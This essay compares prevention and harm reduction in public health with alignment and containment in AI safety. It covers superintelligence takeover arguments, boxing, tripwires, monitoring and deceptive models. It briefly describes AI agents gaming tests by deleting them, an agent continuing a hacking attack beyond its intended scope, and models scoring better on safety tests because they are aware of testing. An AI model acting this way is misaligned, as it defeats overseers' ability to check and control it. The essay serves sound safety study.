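# Prevention and harm reduction in AI risk strategy

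## Prevention, harm reduction and their counterparts in AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce the harms of AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) recommends a definition close to this one. The definition covers two jobs. One is to build AI models that behave as people want, and the other is to limit the damage when a model does not. Researchers, money and computing time are limited, so companies, governments and donors have to decide how to split them between the two jobs.

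Public health has faced a similar choice. Health authorities can try to stop people from doing something dangerous or help them do it more safely, and researchers have measured the results of both approaches. The analogy with AI is imperfect, but it is attractive because public health has decades of trials, while AI safety has mostly arguments and a short record of incidents.

### Abstinence, condoms and clean needles

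Sex education shows the difference between the approaches. An abstinence-only course presents not having sex as the only solution to HIV and other infections. *Do Abstinence-Plus Interventions Reduce Sexual Risk Behavior among Youth?* (Dworkin and Santelli, 2007) describes such courses as restricting what pupils hear about alternatives such as condoms. This is a prevention-only programme because it tries to stop a risky behaviour and offers nothing to those who engage in it anyway. Condoms are harm reduction because they make sex less dangerous without requiring anyone to give it up. Treatment limits what an infection does to someone who has already caught it.

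A layered programme combines prevention with harm reduction, or uses several measures that act at different points. In abstinence-plus teaching, for example, the teacher ranks abstinence first, as the safest choice, then explains condoms for pupils who will not abstain. Comprehensive sex education also covers both but may not rank abstinence first. Ranking abstinence first causes disputes. Dworkin and Santelli note that supporters of comprehensive teaching may accuse abstinence-plus courses of undermining condom use, while supporters of abstinence-only teaching may accuse them of undermining abstinence.

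The harm reduction movement came out of the HIV epidemic among people who inject drugs, who pass the virus on when they share needles. *Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic* traces the practice itself back to 1926, when the British physician Humphrey Rolleston proposed treating opium addiction with morphine or heroin.

The first needle exchange opened in Amsterdam in 1984 in response to fears about hepatitis B, and had little to do with HIV. *Lessons learned from the Amsterdam Cohort Studies among people who use drugs* (van Santen, Coutinho and colleagues, 2021) describes how a pharmacy in the city centre stopped selling cheap syringes in 1983 after customers complained, which raised fears of an outbreak of hepatitis B, a liver infection that also spreads through used needles. A union of drug users proposed handing out free needles, but city health officials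 worried about needles being left in the street, so the two sides agreed to exchange new needles for used ones. Some doctors then thought that HIV was unlikely to spread among the city's drug users because the exchange was already running. The first test results, from 308 drug users in 1986, showed that 28% of those without AIDS-related symptoms had antibodies to HIV. The city expanded the scheme from 100,000 needles and syringes in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988.

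New York and Edinburgh were worse off, with more than half of drug injectors carrying the virus, according to *30 Years on Selected Issues in the Prevention of HIV*. Drucker and Crofts (2017) point out in *Are we anywhere near there yet?* that the US Centers for Disease Control had advised injectors in 1984 to stop sharing equipment, but many could not do so without a clean supply.

Governments could take up harm reduction while still pursuing prevention. In a written answer to Parliament in March 1988, the British minister Tony Newton said that preventing drug misuse mattered more than ever (Hansard, 1988). He also accepted that services should help users reduce the risks to their health, "as an intermediate goal in getting them to stop drug misuse altogether". But he declined to recommend more needle exchanges in England, because an evaluation of 15 pilot schemes had not yet produced enough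 evidence.

Later definitions have mostly dropped the idea of an intermediate goal. WHO's (2025) guide to needle exchange describes harm reduction as work that does not assume stopping drug use is a main aim. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* rules out making abstinence a condition of support. Abstinence may still be some users' own goal.

### Alignment and containment

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Alignment is work to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, so that harmful behaviour does not arise. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Containment means all measures that limit the harm such a model does, including restricted access, monitoring, shutdown, recovery and stronger defences in society.

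Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer on its own, to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent finds that deleting the tests is easier. Alignment would mean training the agent beforehand so that its goal is to repair the program, for example by having people rate samples of its work and rewarding what they approve of. Containment would mean denying the agent permission to change the test files, and keeping a backup in case it changes them anyway.

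Real incidents have gone further than deleted tests. In 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, described a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a case of misalignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents involved, which noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

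Google DeepMind's safety plan has the same two parts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a first line of defence that trains the model to have the right goals and a second that prevents severe harm if the training fails. The second follows computer security practice in treating the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

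Containment also extends beyond the developer's own systems. If the response doesn't stop a failure from growing, society needs resilience to withstand it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda developed from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, gave resilience its own section for the first time because incidents had multiplied despite efforts at prevention. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give examples of resilience measures familiar from emergency planning, such as offline backups and vaccine stockpiles, but say there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against harms from AI.

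Researchers disagree about how far one kind of work can substitute for the other. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for control, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and strong enough safety measures might keep a misaligned one under control. The paper acknowledges that whether any measures are strong enough for a highly capable system is still debated. Großmann argues that even well-aligned systems can do serious damage through their interactions with each other and with human institutions. The two positions are compatible, since a developer can have full control of a system that still does harm.

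### Matching the two fields

The AI safety counterparts of prevention and harm reduction depend on which act is considered risky. If it is a model's bad behaviour, alignment corresponds to prevention and containment to harm reduction. If it is building powerful AI in the first place, prevention means not building it, and alignment and containment are both forms of harm reduction.

| | Sexual health | AI, if the risky act is a model's bad behaviour | AI, if the risky act is building powerful AI |
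|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Teaching abstinence | Alignment | Not building it |
| Harm reduction | Condoms, treatment | Containment | Alignment and containment |
| Layered programme | Abstinence-plus teaching | Alignment with containment | Limits on building, with alignment and containment for whatever developers build anyway |

The word "prevention" is unclear unless it is tied to a specific event. Condoms, for example, prevent infection but not sex. Harm from AI also follows a chain of events: a developer builds a powerful model, the model turns out to be misaligned, it does something harmful, and the damage spreads. Alignment comes after the decision to build and before the harmful act.

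The second reading has serious supporters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to work on alignment, now calls for a halt to all AI development until the alignment problem is solved. On this view, alignment work at a company that keeps building AI is harm reduction. Like a clean needle, it makes a dangerous act safer for people who will not give it up. Which reading fits depends partly on who is choosing. The first suits a company that will build models regardless of advice, because it only has to decide how to divide its safety staff. A government that could still forbid development also has to decide whether to allow it, so the second reading suits it better.

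Some research fits neither category. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss model testing and interpretability (the study of how a model computes its answers) as ways to reduce harm, since both help people predict what a model will do. But a developer can use the same predictions to correct a model in training or to decide what it should not have access to. Budgeting such work entirely as alignment or entirely as containment is therefore partly an accounting choice.

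The people involved also correspond only loosely. Someone who takes a clean needle chooses to do so and is the first to benefit, and Harm Reduction International's definition of harm reduction excludes coercion. A model under containment has made no such choice, and the monitoring protects everyone else. On the second reading, the developers take the risk, but most of the people who might suffer have no part in the decision. Needle exchange also affected bystanders, and Newton's 1988 answer mentioned sexual partners and the babies of infected mothers.

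### What an evaluation can show

Researchers test whether a programme works by comparing people who received it with people who did not. In a randomised trial, they assign people to the programme at random, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. In an observational study, they record what happens when participants' own choices or circumstances determine who receives it.

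Observational evidence from Amsterdam can mislead in both directions. Van Santen and colleagues report that in 1989 and 1990 regular users of the needle exchange injected more often, and had done so for longer, than other injectors, so a naive comparison would make the exchange look worse than it was. Over the following decades new infections fell almost to zero, which makes the exchange look very effective, but drug markets had also changed and many of the people who took the greatest risks had died.

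Randomised trials can still be unreliable if they are run carelessly. Dworkin and Santelli point out that several trials of abstinence-plus teaching lost many of their participants, and that few trial reports described what the comparison group had received. None of the trials directly compared abstinence-plus with abstinence-only teaching, which is the comparison a funder would most like to see.

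Studies usually report results as a relative risk, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. If 20 of 1,000 people in a programme catch an infection (2%), against 40 of 1,000 outside it (4%), the relative risk is 0.5. In absolute terms, the programme prevented 2 infections per 100 people. For a rarer infection, the same relative risk would mean far fewer infections prevented.

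Luck may account for some of that gap. A 95% confidence interval is a range that researchers calculate so that, if they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The usual method takes the natural logarithm of the relative risk and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side. Here the standard error is

√(1/20 − 1/1000 + 1/40 − 1/1000) ≈ 0.27

and, converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.85. All of it lies below 1, so the programme probably helped, though perhaps not by much. With a tenth as many people, 2 infections in 100 against 4 in 100, the relative risk is still 0.5 but the same formula gives an interval from 0.09 to 2.7. That trial would not show that the programme is useless. It would show hardly anything.

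WHO's guide reports that people in Europe with good access to needle exchange had a 76% lower risk of catching hepatitis C (relative risk 0.24). This is an observational association, and WHO gives no confidence interval for it, so it deserves less weight than its size suggests.

What a study counts also matters. Dworkin and Santelli cite a six-year study in which young people who had pledged to remain virgins put off sex for a while, but laboratory tests found no effect on their rate of infection. Behaviour is easier to measure than infections or deaths, but a change in behaviour does not guarantee a change in either. Tests of AI models have the same weakness. Großmann describes an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that a model's awareness of testing can inflate its score.

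People hold three views on how to divide AI safety effort. Some prioritise alignment and treat containment as secondary. Others prioritise preparing for misaligned models because they expect some to appear whatever developers do. A third group favours funding both as defence in depth, which means using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. These groups disagree about how much prevention achieves by itself, and about whether extra protections multiply safety or are vulnerable to a shared failure, a condition that defeats several at once. They also disagree about risk compensation, which is taking more risk because a protection has made the activity safer. In AI, this would mean developers building faster because they trust their safeguards. Finally, they disagree about whether people will notice and correct a misaligned model before the harm is irreversible.

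## The case for putting alignment first

People who put alignment first expect developers to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything from science to military planning. They doubt that anyone could contain it for long, and they expect its first serious failure to leave no chance of recovery. Some of them conclude that alignment should get most of the money and talent. Others doubt that alignment will be ready in time and conclude that nobody should build superintelligence.

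### Why containment may only buy time

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an advanced AI into limiting what it can do and shaping what it is motivated to do, which are roughly containment and alignment. According to Danaher's summary for the IEET, a technology think tank, Bostrom thought either kind of control had to be in place before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too late.

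*Superintelligence 13* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists the limits he considered. "Boxing" cuts the system off from the outside world, "stunting" restricts its abilities or its information, and "tripwires" shut it down if it crosses a boundary in a test it does not know about. The guide suggests that these methods may only stall a superintelligence. They help while people look for something better, as slowing research would, but a less careful developer can overtake one that boxes its system.

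MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* gives reasons to expect the stall to be short. AI has not tended to pause at human level. AlphaGo Zero, for example, went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to far surpassing every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can add computing power more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. A system with those advantages would find ways to escape that the people guarding it had not thought of.

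MIRI also sees a dilemma in containment. A superintelligence buried deep underground, with no network connection or human contact, would do no harm but would be useless. Companies build AI to affect the world, so they give it the access it needs. The health examples have no equivalent of this dilemma. HIV also cannot plan a way around a condom, so a method that blocks the virus this year should still block it next year.

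*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the race between attack and defence as a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap G widens whenever capability grows faster than control. In an invented example where control starts 6 units ahead and capability gains 2 units a year on it, the lead lasts three years. A large investment that doubles the lead to 12 units adds three more years. For more than a one-time extension, defenders would have to make control grow faster. The paper points out that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A widening gap also does not by itself prove that control has become inadequate.

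The argument therefore depends on control permanently growing more slowly than capability, which is hard to establish because defenders can use AI too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes monitoring that aims to work even when the monitored model is trying to defeat it. It also suggests using AI systems that do not act on their own to check the plans of those that do. But it concedes that some leading ideas for letting weaker overseers supervise stronger systems might not scale to superhuman ones. If the overseers have to be powerful AI agents, containment works only if they are aligned. This is probably the best reason to think alignment comes first.

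An aligned model also needs less guarding. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that it is more likely to refuse a user who asks for help with a bioweapon. It could then help with later defences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this "AI for AI safety" and particularly emphasises models that do alignment research. Early success would then help with each new generation of models. Containment might have some of the same benefit, though. *Superintelligence 13* also raises the possibility of getting useful work from an unfriendly AI that remains under control.

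### If the first large failure is final

The second argument for putting alignment first is that people may not survive a failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". If he is right, spending on recovery would not help after such a failure, because nobody would be left to recover.

Recovery mechanisms can fail like anything else, and a superintelligence might also attack them deliberately. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates such a failure with NASA's Viking 1 lander, which could accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive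 a correction.

Yudkowsky uses a second probe, the Mars Observer, to explain why he distrusts testing. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over those months in zero gravity, conditions that tests on Earth had not reproduced. Yudkowsky argues that tests on AI models too weak to kill everyone have the same limitation. Researchers can learn something from them, but the conditions that matter most appear only once a model is strong enough for failure to be fatal.

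Warnings may not help either. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI researchers have measurements but no theory of what they mean. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares their position to that of the company behind the Titan, a tourist submersible whose owner answered safety concerns by pointing to sensors on the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. The company did not understand the hull's material well enough to recognise an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

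Irreversibility weakens the case for only some forms of containment. It makes backups and disaster plans less valuable in proportion to the chance that the first large failure is final. If that chance is 90%, a recovery plan keeps a tenth of the value it would otherwise have. But access limits and monitoring act before the disaster, so irreversibility makes them more valuable, just as it does alignment. Supporters of alignment still need the argument that containment cannot keep up in order to rank alignment above these measures.

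*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) replies that irreversibility is alarming only if failure is also reasonably likely. Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if it contained poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People have sometimes succeeded at hard things the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar enough but less dangerous situations.

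Carlsmith also asks whether the fatal test has to happen. It happens when AI gains what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. One model might have this alone, or several might have it if they coordinated. Many models could even disempower people by seeking power separately, quickly or slowly. He thinks people could use containment to stop any single model from reaching that position, by keeping power spread out and defences strong. He thinks it would be much harder to stop groups of models, because society may come to rely on some powerful models to restrain others.

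Yudkowsky answers that a scheme in which AI models restrain each other is still part of the one attempt, and if it fails there is no second attempt. That is true, but it does not establish how likely the scheme is to fail. Several commenters on his essay thought the real disagreement was about how much researchers can learn from weaker models and apply to stronger ones, which stories about probes cannot settle.

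### How hard alignment is

Both arguments favour alignment only if it is achievable, and its supporters disagree sharply about whether it is. MIRI considers it far out of reach with current methods. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, not by writing goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals, if any, it has formed. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served them well until junk food was invented. A model's goals might likewise fit its developers' intentions during training and depart from them once it has new options.

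MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. This estimate is based on the time available and the methods in use. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky did not argue that alignment would be impossible given enough time and retries.

Others accept much of this diagnosis but are more hopeful. A former OpenAI researcher writes in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that current alignment techniques "won't scale to superhuman AI systems", but also writes, "I am not a doomer". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence that it will happen. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe was between 10% and 90%.

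Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds two weak points in the pessimists' case. The first is the comparison between evolution and AI training, because engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. The second is that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a clean break between models weak enough to study safely and the first model strong enough to be a point of no return. If capability rises gradually, methods that work on one generation have a better chance of working on the next. The pessimists reply that even gradual progress eventually reaches a model that could kill everyone, and no earlier test will have covered that situation.

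Kraus also doubts that the world would be as careless as it is in the book's story of an AI takeover. There, a system able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, gets no real safety testing and faces no meaningful regulation. Those assumptions are already unrealistic, since developers test their models for dangerous behaviour and Europe has its AI Act, but neither is evidence that anyone can align a superintelligence.

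The case for spending more on alignment is strongest if the problem is moderately difficult. If alignment is easy, developers will probably solve it with the effort they already make. If it would take several generations of researchers, as MIRI thinks it easily could, doubling the budget won't solve it in time. People who think alignment is hard but tractable therefore have a better reason to fund it than people who are most afraid it will fail.

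### The case for not building

MIRI accepts this consequence. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a safe method, because its leaders would have to recognise good proposals in a field where people have strong incentives to oversell their own. It mainly recommends not building superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so and survive. The ban would have to be worldwide because, in MIRI's view, a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which, as Kraus describes it, governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

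As a first step, MIRI wants an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Governments would identify the companies involved, track their hardware and confine the most advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. They would also agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how to carry it out. MIRI adds that the same measures could stop lesser accidents, such as bots spreading misinformation during a health emergency. Even the strictest opponents of building AI would therefore be working on something that also serves as containment.

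Anthony Aguirre proposes a milder version in *Keep the Future Human*. He would stop developers from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and have them build AI as a tool instead. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, made another milder proposal in July 2026, to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay gives alignment researchers more time, so it suits people who think the problem can be solved but will take a long time.

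A ban could also fail irreversibly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that if somebody builds the system in secret, there may be no second chance at a ban. In an exchange reproduced in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill makes the related complaint that the book comes closer to relying on a single measure than people who want to try many at once do. The best answer in the exchange is that nobody can be more than 90% confident that everything will go right in a race to superintelligence, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. That is a good reason to want an off switch, but it does not show that governments would agree to use one.

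### Time, proof and other developers

Those who would go ahead with building AI need to solve alignment before they build the models that require it. They usually propose using AI to speed up the research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a model able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a middle stage in which models are capable enough to contribute and aligned enough not to kill anyone. Until researchers know whether that stage exists, other measures have to limit the harm from models that are not yet aligned.

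Developers also have to know when they have succeeded in aligning a model. They can measure how often it misbehaves, but good behaviour under observation is weak evidence if the model might recognise the test. Yudkowsky compares this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of a superintelligence, meaning full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable, partly because nobody can fully verify what it will do. If Haider is right, developers cannot be certain about alignment or containment, though they might still become confident enough to proceed. Supporters of alignment can fairly reply that containment is no easier to verify, since nobody can test it against a superintelligence before one exists.

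The hardest objection to answer is that one company's success in aligning its own models does not align anyone else's. Guest and colleagues describe a "bad principal problem": if the people a model obeys want to do harm, better alignment helps them do it. They also describe a "dangerous valley", where partial alignment makes a model safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too risky for everyone else. Their remedies, nearly all of which are forms of containment, include keeping malicious groups away from large computing clusters, preventing people from stripping the safeguards from powerful models, and strengthening society against misuse.

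The best reply is that alignment methods can spread because they make models more useful as well as safer. This gives companies a commercial reason to adopt methods that work, which they may not have for a costly monitoring system. Guest and colleagues agree that developers already have strong incentives to make their models useful, so they advise governments and charities to fund the alignment work that most reduces large-scale risks. But commercial incentives don't stop a developer who wants a model for an attack, and a model that perfectly follows that developer's orders still counts as aligned.

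## The case for preparing for misaligned models first

Some people argue for preparing for misaligned models first because no company can align its competitors' models. Even if the most careful laboratory fully aligns its own models, others will release models with weaker safeguards or none, and somebody will have to limit the damage.

### Why dangerous models will exist anyway

The cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Helen Toner adds, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that a task that needs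 a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A regulator who wanted to supervise everyone able to build a model of a given ability would therefore have more people to watch each year, perhaps eventually including private citizens.

Safeguards don't solve this problem. Some developers leave them off, as the French company Mistral did with some models so that users could test and refine their own safeguards. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Weights also leak, as Llama's did online a week after Meta started sharing the model with researchers on request.

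These examples are better evidence that people will misuse models than that models will misbehave on their own. To conclude that misaligned models will also be common, one has to assume that alignment is difficult or expensive enough that some developers will neglect it. That is plausible, and many defences work against both problems.

### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps from an AI capability to the damage it causes. A developer builds the capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Alignment and access limits act on the first two steps. The paper is mainly about "adaptation", which means reducing the damage without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Adaptation is therefore the part of containment that still works after a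 developer has lost control of a model.

The paper divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrates them with a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, which are messages tailored to trick a particular employee. Suppose the target is an arms manufacturer:

- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The manufacturer can hide its employees' names and contact details, and the state can make punishment more likely.
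- Defence stops the emails from working once the criminal sends them. The manufacturer can train staff to recognise them, install software that flags them, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy limits the damage after the criminal has stolen the files and sold them to a foreign state. The manufacturer can keep false documents among the real ones. The government can also give knowledgeable employees less reason to go and work for that state, which may need their expertise to make sense of the files.

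The same approach applies to larger risks:

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to catch and prosecute attackers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions |
| Defence | AI that finds and patches weaknesses | Human approval, audits and protection for whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Removing harmful AI systems from important roles |

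Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples of how to look for ideas, and don't claim that any of them would work well. Their defences against loss of control also include research to make AI systems act as people wish even where people cannot supervise them, which is alignment research. Preparing for a threat without alignment becomes harder as the threat gets closer to being a misaligned model with real power.

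The paper recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on AI itself. Putting adaptation first requires a further argument, and the best one is probably about incentives. Companies have commercial reasons to work on alignment, but they earn nothing from a city's drill for restarting its power grid. Governments and charities might therefore achieve more by funding adaptation that companies won't pay for.

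Such preparations are slow, though. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They suggest that developers release powerful models in stages to give everyone else more time to prepare, a period Toner calls an "adaptation buffer".

### Alarms and locks

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that "detection is more important than prevention". By prevention he mainly means training models to refuse harmful requests, which is only part of alignment. He cites a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that a house's alarm, not its lock, keeps burglars out.

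Somebody who seriously wants to build a biological weapon will look for the information elsewhere if a model refuses to help, so someone has to find and stop them. It is also often unclear why a person is asking. If 90% of the people who ask a certain biology question have good reasons, refusing everyone mostly denies help to people with good reasons. Flagging the question for investigation burdens them less, so a company can flag requests that are not suspicious enough to refuse.

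Repeated attempts also favour detection. Suppose a model wrongly answers 5% of dangerous requests. The chance that an attacker gets at least one answer in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Suppose that a monitor detects only 5% of dangerous requests. By the same formula, it has a 92% chance of detecting at least one of the 50. A 5% detection rate is therefore enough to catch most persistent attackers, even though a 5% error rate is enough to defeat the refusal system. But an attacker who finds a wording that the monitor never detects can use it every time, and the calculation no longer holds. Detection also helps only if somebody responds in time.

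One commenter on the essay considered misuse by ordinary customers a tiny part of the risk, but valued detection because catching a model deliberately plotting against its developers would be evidence that might change what companies and governments do. Barak replied that he also meant detection more broadly, because some detection will always be necessary if even a small fraction of models are misaligned.

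Barak acknowledges that monitoring conflicts with privacy and could help governments spy on people. A more serious limitation is that no company monitors a stolen or freely downloaded model running on someone's own computer. The case for preparation began with such models, but detection works best on models that companies still host.

### Defences outside the model

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose dealing with those models by putting the main defences "downstream", at the point where an attack meets its target. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the rest of the plan exists only in the attacker's own program. An email filter can stop the message whichever model wrote it, and a company that sells synthetic DNA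 can screen its orders whether or not its customers used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the defences against misuse will also protect people from misaligned models. This is less convincing than their argument about misuse, because a misaligned agent working inside a company may already have access that an outside criminal would have to steal. They reply that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has proved reliable with less. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

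A deceptive model could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. Deception is the central problem for people who expect superintelligence soon. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

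The main policy they criticise is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that such limits become harder to enforce as costs fall, and that they create single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s.

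They prefer resilience, which they define broadly as the capacity to deal with harm, including by making harm less likely after a shock such as the theft of a model. They sort resilience measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds expertise in government and funds research on risks. The third includes early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They expect these three to help however AI develops. The fourth promotes competition and open models so that defenders have powerful AI too. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

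In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson thought AI's unpredictable dangers could justify restrictions on what companies release. They answered that restrictions provide a few months' delay at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments could enforce nuclear nonproliferation to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

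Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but defenders had the advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Hospitals, schools and power grids still have weak defences. Software is also a favourable example for their argument, since a company can send out a patch much faster than a country can build vaccine factories.

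In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but he has no clear view on biological weapons. He regards AI models' refusals in that area as a way to "buy time" for stronger defences, such as early detection of viruses and rapid vaccines.

Governments may not use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to work together, which the US government does badly. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours defences that "armor the sheep" over those that hunt the wolves. In a discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one commenter doubted that anyone would build such armor in advance, since even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment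 in fast defences. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak called society's lack of preparation the worst news in the field. A donor could conclude from this lack of preparation that money would achieve more in preparation than in alignment, or that institutions would waste it.

### Surviving an unaligned superintelligence

Barak's boldest claim in *Six Thoughts* is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares such a system to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Today's North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but it is poor and isolated now because other countries are much stronger. Barak concludes that the danger from a misaligned system depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He accepts that a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed.

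He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence, and divides its use between attackers, defenders and people with neutral aims such as profit. His condition for survival can be written as

D > kA

where D is the computing power that defenders use, A is what attackers use, and k is the number of units of defence needed to offset one unit of attack. If k is 10, defenders with 50 times the attackers' computing power are safe. If k is 100, they are not. Barak thinks that k varies between technologies but is never infinite, and that killing everyone would be disproportionately hard. He also expects aligned systems, if they hold most of the power, to discover dangerous technologies first and leave people time to prepare.

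Aaron Scher made the main objection in the comments. Scher expects superintelligent systems to produce about a century of technological progress in five years, including many lethal inventions. Defenders would have to stop every one of them. Suppose there are ten such technologies and defenders have a 95% chance of handling each. If the outcomes are independent, their chance of handling all ten is

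0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Even with a 99% chance of stopping each threat, the chance of stopping them all is only about 90%. Multiplying the odds probably understates the true figure, because the same aligned systems would work on every threat, and defenders good enough to stop one would be more likely to stop the next. But Scher's point still holds, because an optimist has to be confident about every dangerous technology.

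Barak replied that Scher seemed to assume attackers have an infinite advantage. Barak argued that people could defend against misaligned systems if they dominated them completely, as the United States dominates North Korea, though he did not promise safety. A balance like that between the United States and Russia would not be enough. Scher answered that a requirement can be finite and still be too high to meet. Deflecting an asteroid is possible in principle, but nobody alive in 1825 could have done it in a few years. For some technologies, the only defence might be to prevent anyone from using them.

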